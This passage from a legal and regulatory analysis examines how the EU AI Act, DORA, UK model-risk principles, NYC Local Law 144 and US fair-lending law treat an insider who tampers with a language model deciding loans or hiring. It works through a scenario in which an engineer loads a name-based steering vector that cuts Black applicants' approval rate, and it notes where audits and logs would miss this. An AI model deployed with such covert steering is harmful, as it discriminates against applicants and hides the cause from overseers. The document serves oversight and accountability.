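The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. This requirement is plainly aimed at outsiders, and an engineer with legitimate access is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The Act's broader duties to manage risk and keep the system robust may still cover tampering by insiders.

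For banks, another EU law does more and already applies. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their computer systems. It does not mention AI, but changing a steering strength on a live server is a change to a computer system, so an EU bank that let one engineer make that change without a record would already be in breach.

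### The UK's principles for banks

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own model-risk principles since May 2024. They cover banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. The regulator's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it is broad enough to cover a language model that reads loan files. There is no exclusion like the one in SR 26-2.

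Two of the expectations matter here. Validators should verify that all of a model's components are working and that the bank has implemented them as intended, which means checking the live system as well as the design. A named senior manager also has to be accountable for the bank's overall approach, so the regulator knows whom to ask if a steering setting goes wrong. The principles are supervisory expectations, not statute, and they leave each bank to choose how it verifies its systems, which could mean anything from comparing hashes every night to reading through the documentation once a year.

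### New York City's rule on hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists a hiring or promotion decision only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by that of the most-selected group. If a tool picks 40% of White candidates and 30% of Black candidates for interview, the ratio is

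30 / 40 = 0.75

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws might make that unwise. An insider who started steering the day after an audit could continue for most of a year before the next one. The later audit would probably show a worse ratio if its data covered the steered decisions, but it would not identify the cause.

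California's civil-rights rules put more emphasis on record-keeping. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep data used in and produced by automated decision systems for four years. An investigator could at least recover the tool's decisions, and might learn the reasons for them if the employer counted its steering settings as part of that data.

### Fair results and proof of the running system

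Some of these rules require an institution to treat people fairly, or at least to measure whether it does. Others concern who changed a system and whether anyone approved the change. An institution can satisfy either kind and still fail the other. A lender may keep perfect logs and still discriminate, or have equal approval rates without knowing which settings produced them.

| Rule | Does it require fair results? | Does it require proof of what was running? | Is it binding? |
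|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Yes, but only intentional discrimination counts since July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | Yes, including unjustified disparate impact | No | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No, it requires a published measurement | No | Yes |
| SR 26-2 | No | No | No, and it excludes generative AI |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | No | It suggests documentation and testing | No |
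| Bank security guidelines and FTC Safeguards Rule | No | Partly, through change control and monitoring | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Partly, through checks for biased data | Partly, through event logs | From December 2027 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | No | Largely, through a record of every change | Yes |
| UK model-risk principles | No | Partly, through verification of the live model | As supervisory expectations |

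None of the rules requires cryptographic evidence, such as an attestation of the serving software tied to each decision. The EU's resilience act comes closest, but the records it requires are reliable only if the people who can edit them are honest.

### One steering change, followed through the rules

Suppose a large US bank receives 28,000 mortgage applications a year, a tenth of them from Black applicants, and decides them with its own copy of an open-weight model. The bank has not approved any steering of the model. An engineer then loads a steering vector built from two sets of names, and the approval rate for Black applicants falls from 27% to 17%.

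The bank should log who changed the setting, when, and the old and new values, and record the settings in force for each decision. No US rule requires exactly that. Regulation B requires the bank to keep the application, the information it used to evaluate it and the refusal notice for 25 months. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so the bank could lawfully discard the files on a refusal nearly three years before the deadline for challenging it. Keeping the log and the files for the full five years would be sensible.

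Whoever compares the live settings with the approved list should notice the steering first, by the next morning if the bank compares them every night. Otherwise, the fair-lending staff would have to detect it. Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race for monitoring, so these staff can test the group separately. They would need about 265 applications from the group, by the formula used earlier, and this bank would take five weeks to receive them. By then, the bank would have denied about 27 people a mortgage because of the steering. If the product were a credit card, the staff would have to estimate applicants' race, for example from names and addresses, because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending.

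The bank would probably be liable even if its managers did not know what the engineer had done. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that ordinary rules on employers' responsibility apply under the Fair Housing Act. A company is therefore liable for discrimination by an employee acting within the scope of the job, whether or not its managers knew. The Court did not automatically extend this liability to the company's owners and officers, so the engineer would be personally liable, but the bank's chief executive would not be liable just for being in charge.

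The bank's best argument would be that the engineer was acting on a private grudge and not on the bank's business. That might succeed if the engineer had broken into a system unrelated to the job, but it is weaker here because the engineer's job was to set up the lending model and the bank supplied the access. If a vendor's employee had changed the setting, the bank would still be the lender that refused the applicants, though it could try to recover its losses from the vendor.

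Under ECOA, the refused applicants could claim their actual losses. The law caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and, in a class action, at the lesser of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. A year of steering at this rate would lead to about 280 refusals, so the class action cap would limit punitive damages to less than $1,800 per person.

The inaccurate refusal letters are a separate problem because the bank itself has a duty to give reasons, whether or not it is blamed for an employee's motives. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in these notices if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. It is doubtful whether deliberate sabotage by an employee can count as the bank's inadvertent error. A bank could at least argue that it does if it required two approvals, compared its settings nightly and caught the change within a day, but not if it let any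 engineer change α on the live server.
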